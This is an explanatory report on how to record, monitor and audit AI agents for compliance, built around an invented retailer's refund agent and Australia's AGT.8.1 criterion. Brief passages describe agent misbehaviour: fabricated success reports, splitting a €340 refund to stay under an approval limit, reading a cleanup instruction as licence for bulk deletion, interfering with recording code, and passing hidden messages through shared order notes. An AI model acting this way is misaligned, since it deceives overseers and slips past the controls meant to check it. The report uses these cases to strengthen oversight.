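# Monitoring AI agents for compliance: what to record, how to test it, and how control frameworks can require it

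## What an AI agent does and what monitoring tools record

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act through tools to pursue a goal. For example, while a chatbot can explain a shop's refund rules, an agent can look up the order, apply the rules and send the money back. Organisations already use agents to write software, deal with customers and automate office work. These actions happen inside databases and payment systems, where no supervisor would see them, so people can only use records to judge whether an agent stayed within its limits.

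Monitoring means checking those records against expectations, continuously or at intervals, and acting on the results. A company that tells a customer or regulator "this agent is monitored" could mean anything from having a dashboard that nobody opens to having an employee review every payment. What must the company record and check for anyone to be able to test that claim?

### The parts of an agent

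The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but it gives a usable list of parts. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a database or move money by itself. The surrounding software gives the model its instructions (a role and some limits, in plain language), passes on the user's request and processes the output. When the output is a request to another program, such as a database query or a payment, that request is a tool call. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it. A run is one task from start to finish.

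Many agents also have memory, a store of information from earlier steps or conversations. A tool can be another agent. For example, a supervising agent might pass a policy question to a specialist sub-agent, which has its own instructions and permissions and makes its own tool calls.

Access controls limit which systems the agent can read or change. Guardrails are automatic checks on what the agent takes in and does. The software may also have to wait for a person at some steps. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action; approves the significant steps and can take over at any time; approves only at critical steps or failures; or only observes and perhaps audits afterwards.

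Testing before launch cannot replace records of later behaviour, partly because the same input can produce different behaviour at different times. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives this as one reason to keep measuring AI systems once they are in use.

### One run of a refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent completes 20,000 runs a month, with an average of 15 events per run, or 300,000 events a month. An event is one recorded occurrence in a run, such as a tool call, an approval or an error. The payment company's own ledger lists 12,000 refunds a month from this agent. If no run issues more than one refund, three in five runs end in a refund. In the others, the agent refuses, answers a question or passes the customer to staff.

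Monitoring tools commonly record a run as a trace, which consists of one or more spans. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many of these tools support, defines a span as a single unit of work, with a name, timings and other data attached. A trace follows one request through a system. Its root span covers the request from start to finish, and the other spans are nested beneath it. For an agent, the trace is the linked record of all the events in one run.

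In the invented run below, a customer writes that a €340 coffee machine arrived cracked. The retailer requires an employee to approve any refund above €250.

| | What happens | Span it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's message starts the run | `invoke_agent refund_agent` (the root span, open until the run ends) |
| 2 | The model receives the message and requests the order | `chat` |
| 3 | The software looks up the order | `execute_tool get_order` |
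| 4 | The model requests the refund policy | `chat` |
| 5 | The software fetches the passage on damaged goods | `retrieval refund_policy` |
| 6 | The model requests the carrier's delivery record | `chat` |
| 7 | The software fetches the delivery record | `execute_tool get_delivery` |
| 8 | The model proposes a full refund | `chat` |
| 9 | A fixed rule compares €340 with the €250 limit and holds the refund | `check_limit` |
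| 10 | An employee approves the refund | `human_approval` |
| 11 | The software sends the refund request to the payment company | `execute_tool issue_refund` |
| 12 | The model receives the response and requests a status check | `chat` |
| 13 | The software asks the payment company whether the refund went through | `execute_tool get_refund_status` |
| 14 | The model writes a reply | `chat` |
| 15 | The software sends the reply to the customer | `execute_tool send_message` |

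Most of these span names follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared vocabulary still in development. As of April 2026 it listed eight operations, none of them a human approval or a limit check. Builders may add their own names, as the retailer's builder did in rows 9 and 10. A builder who used only the listed operations could leave out both rows, which an auditor would probably ask for first.

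Fifteen spans is a small number. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of how to find faults using agents' traces, reports runs of tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in a representative run of a database assistant. It also argues that, to be useful for diagnosis, a trace must record each agent's identity, guardrail decisions and hand-offs between agents, as well as model and tool calls.

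### What the record holds, and what it misses

The reply to the customer ("we have refunded €340") would read the same if the employee had approved the refund an hour after the money left. The trace shows which came first, because each span has a start time and an end time. *A²E* (2026), which describes software for auditing agents, says more generally that spans preserve information nobody can recover from the final response, including which operation led to which.

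Besides traces, monitoring tools keep two older kinds of record, metrics and logs. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of tool calls that fail. A sudden rise in refunds per hour shows staff that something has changed, but not which customers were affected or why. A log is a timestamped message from a program, and it need not belong to any particular request. Logs become much more useful once each line carries a trace identifier. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund handled by several agents. The policy agent finds the customer eligible but puts the reason in a field with the wrong name. A third of a second later, the payment interface rejects the request because it has no reason code. The error appears under the tool agent, but an engineer can follow it back to the policy agent's mistake because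 the log lines share a trace identifier.

A trace can also record every step but leave out most of the content. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording the messages to and from the model is opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats the search text and the retrieved documents the same way. On default settings, row 5 would therefore show that the agent consulted the refund policy, when it did so, and whether the lookup failed. It would not include the retrieved passage, so a reviewer could not tell from that span whether the policy allowed the refund.

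An agent can also break a rule when every status code indicates success. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that should keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call returns a success status. In another example, an expenses agent classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span in the trace completes normally. A reviewer can find these failures only by comparing the record with the rule.

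It is less clear how much of the record the reviewer needs. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) states that the field has no defined unit of observation for agents, and that a single model call is too small while a full run takes a lot of work to examine. It also notes that errors can surface late, as when an outdated memory at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. This is a reason not to check steps one at a time, at least for agents with long runs.

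### Observability, monitoring and auditing

Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what a system did and why. For example, a customer might complain in March about a refund that a retailer's agent refused in January. If the retailer can find out from its records what happened, the agent was observable in that respect. The analyst firm KuppingerCole distinguishes observability from visibility, which is knowing that the agent exists.

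Monitoring an AI agent requires a person or program to compare its records with an expectation and respond. This is the definition worth holding a company to, and it is close to what Rao and colleagues call compliance monitoring, which measures whether a system adheres to laws, standards, controls and the like. They use "monitoring" more broadly, for any type of measurement, including data collection. Under that broader definition, an agent would count as monitored even if no person or program ever read its stored traces.

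An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a record achieves little when nobody acts on it. They built 32 small tasks, ran each three times, and altered a decision in 72 of the 96 runs, for example by having the agent skip a policy check or pick the wrong order. All the setups they compared collected the same data. Without intervention, 25% of runs reached the correct final state with no unsafe operation. Repair after the run corrected the final state in 99% of cases, but half the runs still contained an unsafe operation, since a later correction does not undo a change to the wrong order. When a detector checked the record during the run and could interrupt, the share of runs free of unsafe operations rose from 50% to 87.5%. The detector caught all 72 faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs, probably in large part because the tasks were small and the errors were planted.

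An audit tests whether someone outside the team can confirm the team's account. KuppingerCole's test is whether the organisation can give an auditor a report and not just a log file. Outside confirmation matters because people may not trust internal compliance monitoring. At one of the workshops behind the NIST report, a participant asked how anyone can trust it when there are so many compliance failures.

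### Controls and the evidence for them

A control is a measure that an organisation commits to and that someone can check. For example, an employee at the retailer already approves every refund above €250 before the agent sends it.

Financial auditors separate the design of such a control from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the problem when run as intended. In this case, the software must hold the refund until an approval arrives, and the employee must see enough of the case to judge it. A control is operating effectively if it worked throughout a period. A 2006 rule from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, required auditors to determine whether a control "operated as designed" and whether the person performing it had the authority and qualifications to do so. PCAOB's *AS 2201* now governs audits of companies' controls over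 financial reporting. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for the 2026 accounting exam, still teaches the distinction and adds that asking staff is not sufficient evidence that a control operated. Inspecting records, watching the control at work or performing it again provides stronger evidence.

For the refund agent, a manager's assurance that "we always approve the big ones" is weak evidence. A screenshot of the €250 setting is better, but it only shows the control's design on one day. To show that the control operated from January to March, the retailer would need a record of every refund above €250 in those months, each with an authorised person's approval given before the refund call.

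Even that could mean little if the employee approves everything without reading it. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a very low rate or very fast responses may mean they are rubber-stamping.

Monitoring is a control too, and it can fail in the same way. The retailer might have a well-designed alert for large refunds made without approval, then discover in June that a software update had disabled it in March.

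### Who sees which part of the record

No one party holds the full record of the coffee-machine refund. The model provider runs the model on its own servers, where it receives the input text and returns the output. Its staff could find the proposal to refund €340, but would know about the approval or the payment only if the software included them in a later request. The agent builder wrote the surrounding software and so determined which steps produce a span, but it may see nothing once the retailer is running the agent. The retailer, as the deployer (the party that puts the agent to use), has the order database, the customer's messages, the approvals and any traces the builder's product lets it export. The payment company, as a tool owner, has the amount, the time, the credentials behind the request and the outcome, but no information about the complaint or the policy.

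One organisation can fill several of these roles, and a retailer that builds its own agent will see more, but joining the records still takes work. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that keeps a separate log for each, so following a request from one agent to the next requires joining the logs. When the logs belong to different companies, there are also legal and commercial obstacles. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. IMDA advises deployers to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history, and to consider another product or a narrower use if a supplier cannot provide them.

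The auditor comes last and starts with no evidence. Almost everything in the audit file will come from the retailer or the builder, and both have an interest in what the auditor concludes. Neither of them writes the payment company's ledger, so the auditor can check the traces against the 12,000 refunds it records each month.

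## Why governance frameworks have struggled to specify agent monitoring

Few people who work with deployed AI systems dispute that someone should monitor them, but frameworks have trouble stating what the monitoring consists of. NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, describes this difficulty in detail because it collects practitioners' complaints and open questions instead of proposing rules.

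### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The center's staff also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are only near-verbatim.

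The sorting produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the invented refund agent.

| Category | What it measures | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of decisions that match the refund policy |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Failed payment calls and slow replies |
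| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its output is good | Whether customers understand why the agent refused |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Messages that try to trick the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards, controls and guidelines | Refunds above €250 sent without approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Whether some groups of customers get refused more often |

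If a framework required only "monitoring", the retailer could meet the requirement with any row of this table, including the one about slow replies.

For functionality, practitioners mostly wanted to know how to measure things, such as how to detect a gradual decline in performance or what to do without a reliable set of correct answers to compare against. For compliance, Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggled mainly with what to monitor, and less with how to monitor it.

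The evidence for that finding is limited. Compliance accounted for a smaller share of the remarks and excerpts than most other categories, and the report lists only two challenges specific to it: few organisations track breaches of their terms of service, and policy is complex and keeps changing. The evidence also stops in mid-2025 and concerns generative AI in general, including agents. Still, the finding is consistent with what attendees said elsewhere, including one who complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". NIST's *New Report*, the agency's web summary of the findings, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

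### Events, behaviour and purpose

A rule about recording an agent's events has to define an event, but tools define events differently. The coffee-machine refund produced 15 spans under OpenTelemetry's conventions, including the two the builder added. *EffGen* (2026) describes software for building agents on small language models, with six types of span: the run, each pass through the agent's loop, model calls, tool calls, routing decisions and retries. If each model call starts a new pass and the policy lookup counts as a tool call, the same refund would produce 19 spans in that software, with none for the limit check or the approval.

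Other designs divide the run differently. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) divides it into sessions, agent steps, model calls and messages between agents. *AgentTrace* (2026) sorts records into cognitive, operational and contextual types, which keeps the agent's deliberation in separate records.

The choice of unit matters most when a rule contains a percentage. Suppose a framework required organisations to record at least 95% of an agent's events. The retailer's 12,000 refund calls make up 4% of its 300,000 monthly events, so it could fail to record any of them and still comply, with 96% of events recorded. A shared format would not solve this. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark that removes parts of agents' records to see which failures can still be diagnosed, points out that telemetry standards specify how tools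 capture and exchange evidence, but not whether the evidence is enough to answer a particular question.

Agents also vary in how they handle the same request. Given two identical complaints about a coffee machine, an agent might look up the carrier's delivery record before proposing a refund in one run and skip the lookup in the other. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a fundamental shift from traditional software, where security and control relied on largely predictable workflows. A framework therefore cannot list the correct steps in order and have an auditor check that the agent followed them.

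This variation also limits what an auditor can learn by repeating a control. The auditor can still reapply the fixed rule that compares €340 with €250, but repeating the model's decision is much less informative. *Towards an Agent Operating System* explains that replaying a run does not reproduce its failures.

An agent's behaviour also changes with its circumstances. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) argues that existing frameworks assume an agent's working constraints stay as configured at deployment. Its results contradict that assumption, because framing, context and social signals affected whether agents complied. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) goes further and calls defining the acceptable range of behaviour for an agent with many tools, and then monitoring the agent against it, an unsolved engineering problem.

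That seems right for the full range of behaviour, but narrower rules don't have this problem. For example, a run either follows or breaks the rule "No refund above €250 goes out before an authorised person approves it", whatever route the agent took.

Other rules depend on why the agent acted, which is harder to establish. The retailer might allow €40 goodwill refunds for late deliveries. One customer's parcel was late, while another customer convinced the agent of a delay that never happened. Both runs contain the same tool call, with the same amount and success status. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an agent that treats an instruction to clean up old records as permission for bulk deletion. The deletion tool's log would show a valid request.

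Combinations of actions cause a similar problem. The refund agent might be allowed to read any customer's order and to email any customer, but not to put one customer's address in an email to another. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that standard access controls will not reliably detect a breach when each of its two steps is permitted.

The reviewer could ask the agent for its reasons, but agents under pressure can fabricate reports of success, so the reviewer also needs outside evidence that supports the agent's account. For the €40 refund, that evidence could include the carrier's delivery date.

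### Accounts and split records

The payment company can identify the agent's refunds only because the agent has its own credentials. If the agent shared an account with customer service staff, the ledger would combine all their refunds into a single total. If it used one employee's account, thousands of its refunds would be recorded under that employee's name.

A requirement to monitor each agent therefore assumes that records distinguish one agent from another, which they often don't. Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as not yet standardised or mature. OpenTelemetry's agent conventions require an agent's identifier only "if applicable". Giving each agent a dedicated account helps, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* argues that an account is too static to serve as an agent's identity, since the agent's goal, model and skills can change while the account stays the same.

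Controls on what agents may access have recently improved more than records of what they do. Many companies connect agents to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard whose latest release lets an IT department decide centrally which agents may reach which systems. Duraphe welcomed this change in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), but the protocol still lacked built-in standards for tracing and logging. The retailer could therefore prove that its agent had permission to use the payment tool but still be unable to say who authorised the €340.

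A framework must also specify which company each rule applies to, because several companies hold parts of the record. A rule for the retailer may require records that only the model provider has, but a provider subject to the same rule would not know which order a model call concerned. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) describes the same problem in cost accounting. Providers' bills cannot show what one order cost because providers never see where a customer's transactions begin and end. Adding the agent's name to the bill does little to help, because one agent handles thousands of transactions in a billing period.

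This obstacle looks easier to overcome than the others. Acharya simulated a system that matches records by trace identifier where possible and otherwise by business data such as order numbers. The system kept cost coverage above 99% even when no trace identifiers passed between systems. The data were synthetic and the purpose was accounting, so the result may not apply to an investigation of a disputed refund.

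Providers have also begun to share more data. In October 2026 Anthropic launched a public beta that lets developers send traces from its platform to their own monitoring tools, as Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*. The retailer would then have more of the provider's part of the record, but nothing from the payment company.

### Different uses, privacy and changing tools

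Three in five of the refund agent's runs end in a refund. Whether that is too many depends on what the shop sells and what went wrong that month. A batch of cracked coffee machines, for example, should raise the figure. The refund rate is meaningless for an agent that books medical appointments. Attendees told NIST that each use has its own logic for generating metrics, which prevented them from building simple monitoring features that work across uses. Anyone writing a general framework has much the same difficulty specifying what to monitor.

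Framework writers could try to avoid choosing measures by requiring organisations to record everything. The retailer would then store names, addresses, photographs of people's kitchens and whatever customers volunteer about their health or finances. Removing names would not fully protect customers' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could identify a user even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. Masking and access limits can reduce the risk, but framework writers would still have to decide how much detail is enough.

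A framework that names the technical fields to record will quickly go out of date. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span that records the refund agent's policy lookup. A framework that had copied its list from version 1.36 would now require a field that the conventions have dropped and would omit the policy lookup.

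Two builders can both follow OpenTelemetry's AI conventions and still record different fields, because OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep emitting an older version of them by default. The conventions still had the status "Development" in November 2026, according to Acharya.

Someone also has to keep the recording code working. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work required for each new agent-building toolkit: finding places in the software to attach the recording code, mapping the toolkit's operations to the conventions, testing the result, and maintaining it as the toolkit changes. A routine update could therefore cause the retailer's traces to lose a step, even if the rule and the agent's task stayed the same.

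### The wording of AGT.8.1

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) had to write monitoring rules despite these obstacles. On 4 June 2026, DTA announced the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which covers agents from design to decommissioning. Agencies "must" meet criterion AGT.8.1: "Continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with its ..." The addendum also requires "ongoing testing and monitoring" of individual agents and monitoring of "the entire agentic AI system".

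If the retailer were a government agency, two auditors could disagree about almost every word.

| Words in AGT.8.1 | What a lenient auditor might accept | What a strict auditor might expect |
|---|---|---|
| "continuously" | A sample of runs every month, all year round | A check on every run while it is under way |
| "monitor" | Stored traces that staff can consult | Comparison with stated rules, and action on the results |
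| "individual" | One set of figures for the refund agent | Separate figures for each version or running copy |
| "agents" | The agent that deals with the customer | Every sub-agent as well |
| "interact" | A count of tool calls | The content of each request and response |
| "its environment" | The retailer's own databases | The payment company, the carrier and the customers too |
| "ongoing testing" | The launch tests, repeated after each update | Regular tests on the live system |
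| "entire agentic AI system" | The model and the software around it | The outside tools and the employees who approve refunds as well |

The lenient readings are plausible. At a NIST workshop an attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and stored traces that nobody reads would satisfy NIST's broad definition of monitoring. The word "its" is also ambiguous, because the sentence refers to agents in the plural and does not make clear whose environment it means.

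DTA follows these sentences with 13 measures. Several would help the strict auditor, such as checking that an agent acts only within its permitted scope, following the sequence of its actions and watching tools for misuse. But DTA introduces the list with "This may include", so the retailer could choose only one measure, alerts for high processor use, token use (the amount of text the model handles) or slow responses. None of those alerts would go off if the agent paid out €340 without approval at its normal speed.

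DTA's addendum uses firmer wording elsewhere. Criterion AGT.6.1, on testing agents against unexpected inputs, is also a "must", and its list opens with "This includes". The list under AGT.2.1, on memory, opens the same way, although agencies only "should" meet that criterion. An auditor might infer that DTA deliberately made the monitoring measures optional, but it is just as possible that the drafters gave the difference little thought.

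Under the next criterion, AGT.8.2, agencies "should" establish a control tower, a central layer for overseeing which agents are running and their risks, costs and compliance. Audit trails, the record an auditor would most want, are among the things a control tower "may include", so they are optional even for agencies that follow the recommendation.

Other criteria partly fill the gap. AGT.1.1 suggests keeping records that link accountability to an agent's actions, again under "may include". AGT.2.1 recommends capturing all the information needed for record keeping, including inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. In AGT.1.2, DTA also advises agencies to monitor agents and tools in other companies' systems, but the criterion does not explain how an agency would obtain the records. The older AI technical standard still applies as well.

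### General or specific wording

DTA had reason to write in general terms, since AGT.8.1 has to suit an agent that drafts meeting notes as well as one that pays benefits. DTA describes the addendum as best practice guidance and recognises that "different use cases require different levels of control and oversight". Better-known frameworks take the same approach. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) observes that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act, among others, describe what organisations should govern and document but intentionally stay independent of how any platform works internally.

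Rules go out of date when they name products or fields, and a precise rule can avoid naming either. For example, a rule that required a record of the amount, time and approver of each refund would still apply if OpenTelemetry renamed all its fields. Supporters of general wording can say that it also survives technical change, as AGT.8.1 does, and that it fits many uses and leaves judgement to the people who know the risk.

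The variety of uses is a better argument. A national standard could not sensibly contain the retailer's €250 limit, but it could require each organisation to write down its own limit and let the auditor hold the organisation to it. AGT.8.1 could be rewritten this way.

The retailer's staff probably know better than any standards body which refunds are risky, but they also have to pay for the monitoring and answer for what it finds. Attendees told NIST that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that those without enough AI experts could have blind spots and be overconfident. An auditor can respect a judgement that staff recorded in advance, with reasons. Without such a record, the auditor cannot tell whether staff decided against a check or never thought of it.

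The argument against general requirements is that they can't be audited because nobody can fail them. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) calls the NIST framework too general for risks specific to agents and warns that, without measures suited to agents, oversight may rely on checklists instead of evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that wide discretion for AI providers under the EU's AI Act could weaken the constraints on agents.

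Taken literally, the claim that nobody can fail is too strong. Imagine four retailers with the same refund agent:

- Retailer A keeps no records of what the agent does.
- Retailer B stores every trace and reads none of them.
- Retailer C has an alert for slow responses.
- Retailer D checks every refund above €250 for an earlier approval and investigates the exceptions.

Retailer A fails AGT.8.1 on any reading, but the other three could all pass, depending on the auditor. The criterion can therefore distinguish some monitoring from none, which is useful while many agencies are only starting to use agents. It does not distinguish D from B, which is the distinction a customer or regulator would want. It also would not reliably catch a disabled check, because D could point to whatever else was still running and say it had monitored continuously.

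Specific wording can also fail. A rule might require a recorded approval before any refund above €250. An agent could then split a €340 refund into two of €170 and comply without any approval. Attendees at the NIST workshops raised this kind of problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people use it as a target. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data is easy to get. The processor alerts on DTA's list may be an example of the streetlight effect.

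The split refund justifies adding a limit on the total refunded per order, and further corrections should be expected. But it gives little reason to prefer AGT.8.1, which could allow the same two payments and states no limit for the auditor to correct.

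## Choosing what to record and where to capture it

DTA's wording leaves each agency to decide what its monitoring consists of, and most companies have no more specific guidance. The decisions are easier to make and to audit in this order: list the agents, list what each one can act on, work out which events would reveal the harms that matter, fix the fields of each record, and then choose the software that captures them. A team that starts by switching on a tracing product gets whatever the product records by default, which may not include approvals.

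### List the agents

The inventory needs one entry per agent. The refund agent's entry would list the person responsible for it, its purpose, its model, the version of its instructions, the accounts it uses, the tools and sub-agents it can call, and where its records go. Without this inventory, nobody can calculate coverage, which is the share of agents, and of their channels of action, that leave records. A retailer with complete traces for one agent and none for its other three covers one agent in four, but an auditor could not tell this from the traces alone.

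Finding agents that nobody declared is the hard part. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems shadow AI, after the older problem of employees adopting cloud services without telling the IT department. For example, a developer builds a prototype that calls a model provider with a personal or team API key, and the prototype becomes a product feature without anyone reviewing it.

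AI Trust OS builds its inventory of AI systems from records that the organisation already has. Engineers commonly send traces of model calls to commercial tools such as LangSmith or Datadog to find errors and watch costs, and each trace identifies the model and the agent or program that called it. A program scans these traces and automatically registers any AI system that the organisation had not documented. It uses short-lived, read-only credentials and leaves out the text of prompts, so compliance staff can build the inventory without reading customers' messages.

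Bandara and colleagues argue that such records form a more complete and current inventory than any list kept by hand. That is plausible for systems that send traces, but a developer who uses a personal key and never connects a tracing tool leaves no record in LangSmith. Such a developer is probably also the least likely to fill in a registration form.

The retailer should therefore also check places where an undeclared agent can't easily avoid leaving traces, such as model providers' invoices, expense claims for AI subscriptions, lists of keys and service accounts, and network traffic to model providers. Each of these can miss some agents. The retailer should start with the accounts that can issue refunds, because an agent needs credentials with the payment company to pay out money.

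### List what each agent can act on

A channel of action is any route by which an agent can change something or pass on information. In the coffee-machine run, the refund agent used four tools to look up the order, the policy, the delivery record and the refund's status, and two more to send a payment request and a message. Only the last two were supposed to change anything.

That list describes what the builder intended, but the agent's permissions may allow more. Suppose the order tool passes on any database query the model writes, and the database account it uses can add notes to orders as well as read them. The agent then has a channel that isn't in any tool description. Two runs dealing with the same order could leave messages for each other in the notes.

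It is safer to build the list from permissions: what each account can do, which network addresses the agent's machine can reach, and which storage several agents can both read and write. The agent's memory and sub-agents also belong on the list. The model provider does too, because every model call sends customers' text to another company.

### Work back from harms to events

For each harm, the retailer can ask what a reviewer would need to establish afterwards, and record the events that answer the question.

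| Harm | What a reviewer must establish | Events to record |
|---|---|---|
| A refund above €250 goes out without approval | Whether an authorised person approved this amount before the call | Limit check, approval, refund call |
| The agent splits a refund to stay under the limit | How much the order has received in total | Every refund call, with its order number |
| The money goes to the wrong account | Whether the refund went back to the card that paid | Refund call, with a reference to the destination |
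| One customer's address reaches another customer | Whose data the agent read and whom it wrote to | Each read of a customer's details, each outgoing message |
| The agent refuses a refund that the policy allows | What the agent relied on when it refused | The refusal and the policy passage it retrieved |
| An update changes the agent's behaviour unnoticed | When the model, instructions or permissions changed | Every change of configuration |

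The last two rows are easy to forget. A refusal needs no tool call, so a record of tool calls alone would miss the 8,000 or so runs a month that end without a refund. A configuration change happens outside any run, so it appears in no trace. The retailer should also record attempts that failed or that a guardrail blocked. A refund that the limit check stopped is evidence that the check works, and a sudden increase in such attempts is worth investigating.

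This method only covers harms that somebody thought of, and a new type of fraud might depend on a detail that no row of the table mentions. A reasonable compromise is to record the time, agent, operation and outcome of every step, and keep full detail for the events in the table. Customers' privacy and reviewers' time are tighter limits than storage, since 300,000 events a month at 10 kilobytes each take up 3 gigabytes. European standards also contain event lists, which the retailer may have to add to its own.

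### Write out one record in full

This is what the retailer might keep for the refund call in the coffee-machine run. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sent 12 November 2026, 10:42:07.310 UTC; answered 10:42:08.064 | Agent software |
| Run | Trace `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Agent software |
| Agent | `refund_agent`, version 3.2 | Builder's release record |
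| Model | Requested `model-x`; answered by `model-x-2026-09-15` | Agent software and the model provider's response |
| Instructions | Version 14, in force since 3 November | Configuration store |
| Account | `svc-refund-agent` | Payment company's credentials |
| Tool | `issue_refund`, version 2 | Agent software |
| Arguments | Order 581204; €340.00; original card; damaged on arrival; one-time key `r-581204-1` | The request as sent |
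| Result | Accepted; refund number 90417733 | Payment company's response |
| Authorising person | Employee 2207, refunds supervisor; approved €340.00 on order 581204 at 10:41:52 | Approval system |
| Policy applied | Refund policy of 1 October 2026, damaged goods, section 4; €250 limit rule, result "hold" | Policy store and limit check |

The record has two model names, the one requested and the one that responded, because a provider can put a newer model behind an unchanged name. OpenTelemetry has a separate field for each, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as respective examples. Its provider field is less reliable because the recording software fills it in to the best of its knowledge, and the value may differ from the company that ran the model.

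OpenTelemetry offers an opt-in field for the full text of the instructions. Recording a version number instead takes less space if the retailer stores the text once under that number, and it lets a reviewer find every run that used version 14.

The recorded arguments should be those the software sent. The model's proposal is a separate event, and a fault after the proposal but before the software sends the arguments could change €34.00 to €340.00.

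The approval also needs its own amount and order number. If it contained only "approved by employee 2207", an auditor could not rule out that the employee had approved a different refund.

The name "policy applied" slightly overstates what the last field shows. The record can show that the agent retrieved section 4 and that the fixed rule ran, but not that the model followed section 4. A reviewer has to judge that by comparing the passage with the outcome. If the retailer opts in to recording retrieved documents, OpenTelemetry calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each. An identifier is enough only if the retailer also keeps old versions of the policy.

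### Choose where to capture each event

Most of these values could come from more than one place. The four main capture points for an agent are code inside the agent software, a gateway (one program that all tool calls pass through), the machine's operating system, and the tool's own log.

| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses | How it could omit an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the agent software | Model calls, retrieved passages, limit checks, approvals and tool calls, in order | Anything outside the functions the recording code covers | An update removes the code, a setting disables it, or an agent that can run commands interferes with it |
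| Gateway | Every call that passes through, with the account, tool, arguments and response | The reasons for a call, steps inside the agent software, calls by another route | Someone gives the agent a direct connection to a tool |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | The meaning of encrypted traffic, where €34 and €340 look alike | An administrator excludes a program, or the agent runs on another company's machine |
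| Tool's own log | What the tool did, whoever asked | Refusals, attempts blocked earlier, reasons, approvals held elsewhere | The tool's owner doesn't log that kind of request, or deletes entries |

Code inside the agent software gives the fullest record, and for some events, such as the passage the model received, it may be the only source the retailer has. But the builder or retailer controls this code, and it can stop recording without anyone noticing. pkg.go.dev (2026) documents a Go-language package whose tracing functions do nothing when an operator has disabled tracing. An early version of the tracing code that Kludex (2026) wrote for the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit also did nothing if OpenTelemetry's library was missing. This design is sensible, because a fault in the tracing shouldn't stop a refund, but it also means the agent can keep paying customers with no record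 and no error message.

Gateways have become easier to use for this purpose. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) announced that its July 2026 release would require each tool call over HTTP, the web's standard protocol, to carry the operation and the tool's name in headers, which a gateway can read without opening the body. Tool servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. Builders can also copy chosen arguments into headers, according to the release's change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a gateway could record the amount of each refund without storing the customer's complaint. These headers don't help with a tool that runs on the agent's own machine and communicates with it directly, without HTTP.

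*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes operating-system monitoring that tracks processor use, memory use and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. It reports that this monitoring adds little overhead, but that general-purpose tools can't tell whether a jump in computing reflects an ordinary data lookup or a successful attack on the model. Monitoring at this level is useful mainly for agents that can run their own commands. The refund agent can't, so the retailer could reasonably leave it out.

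Traccia is a commercial product that captures events inside the agent's execution path, using an extended version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, and turns them into compliance evidence. Naik and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind it, argue that separate tools are inadequate and that organisations need a unified system. Evidence spread across several products is indeed hard to search and to connect to a rule. But a unified system with only one capture point has only one account of events, so if the recording code misses a refund, nothing else in the system will reveal the gap.

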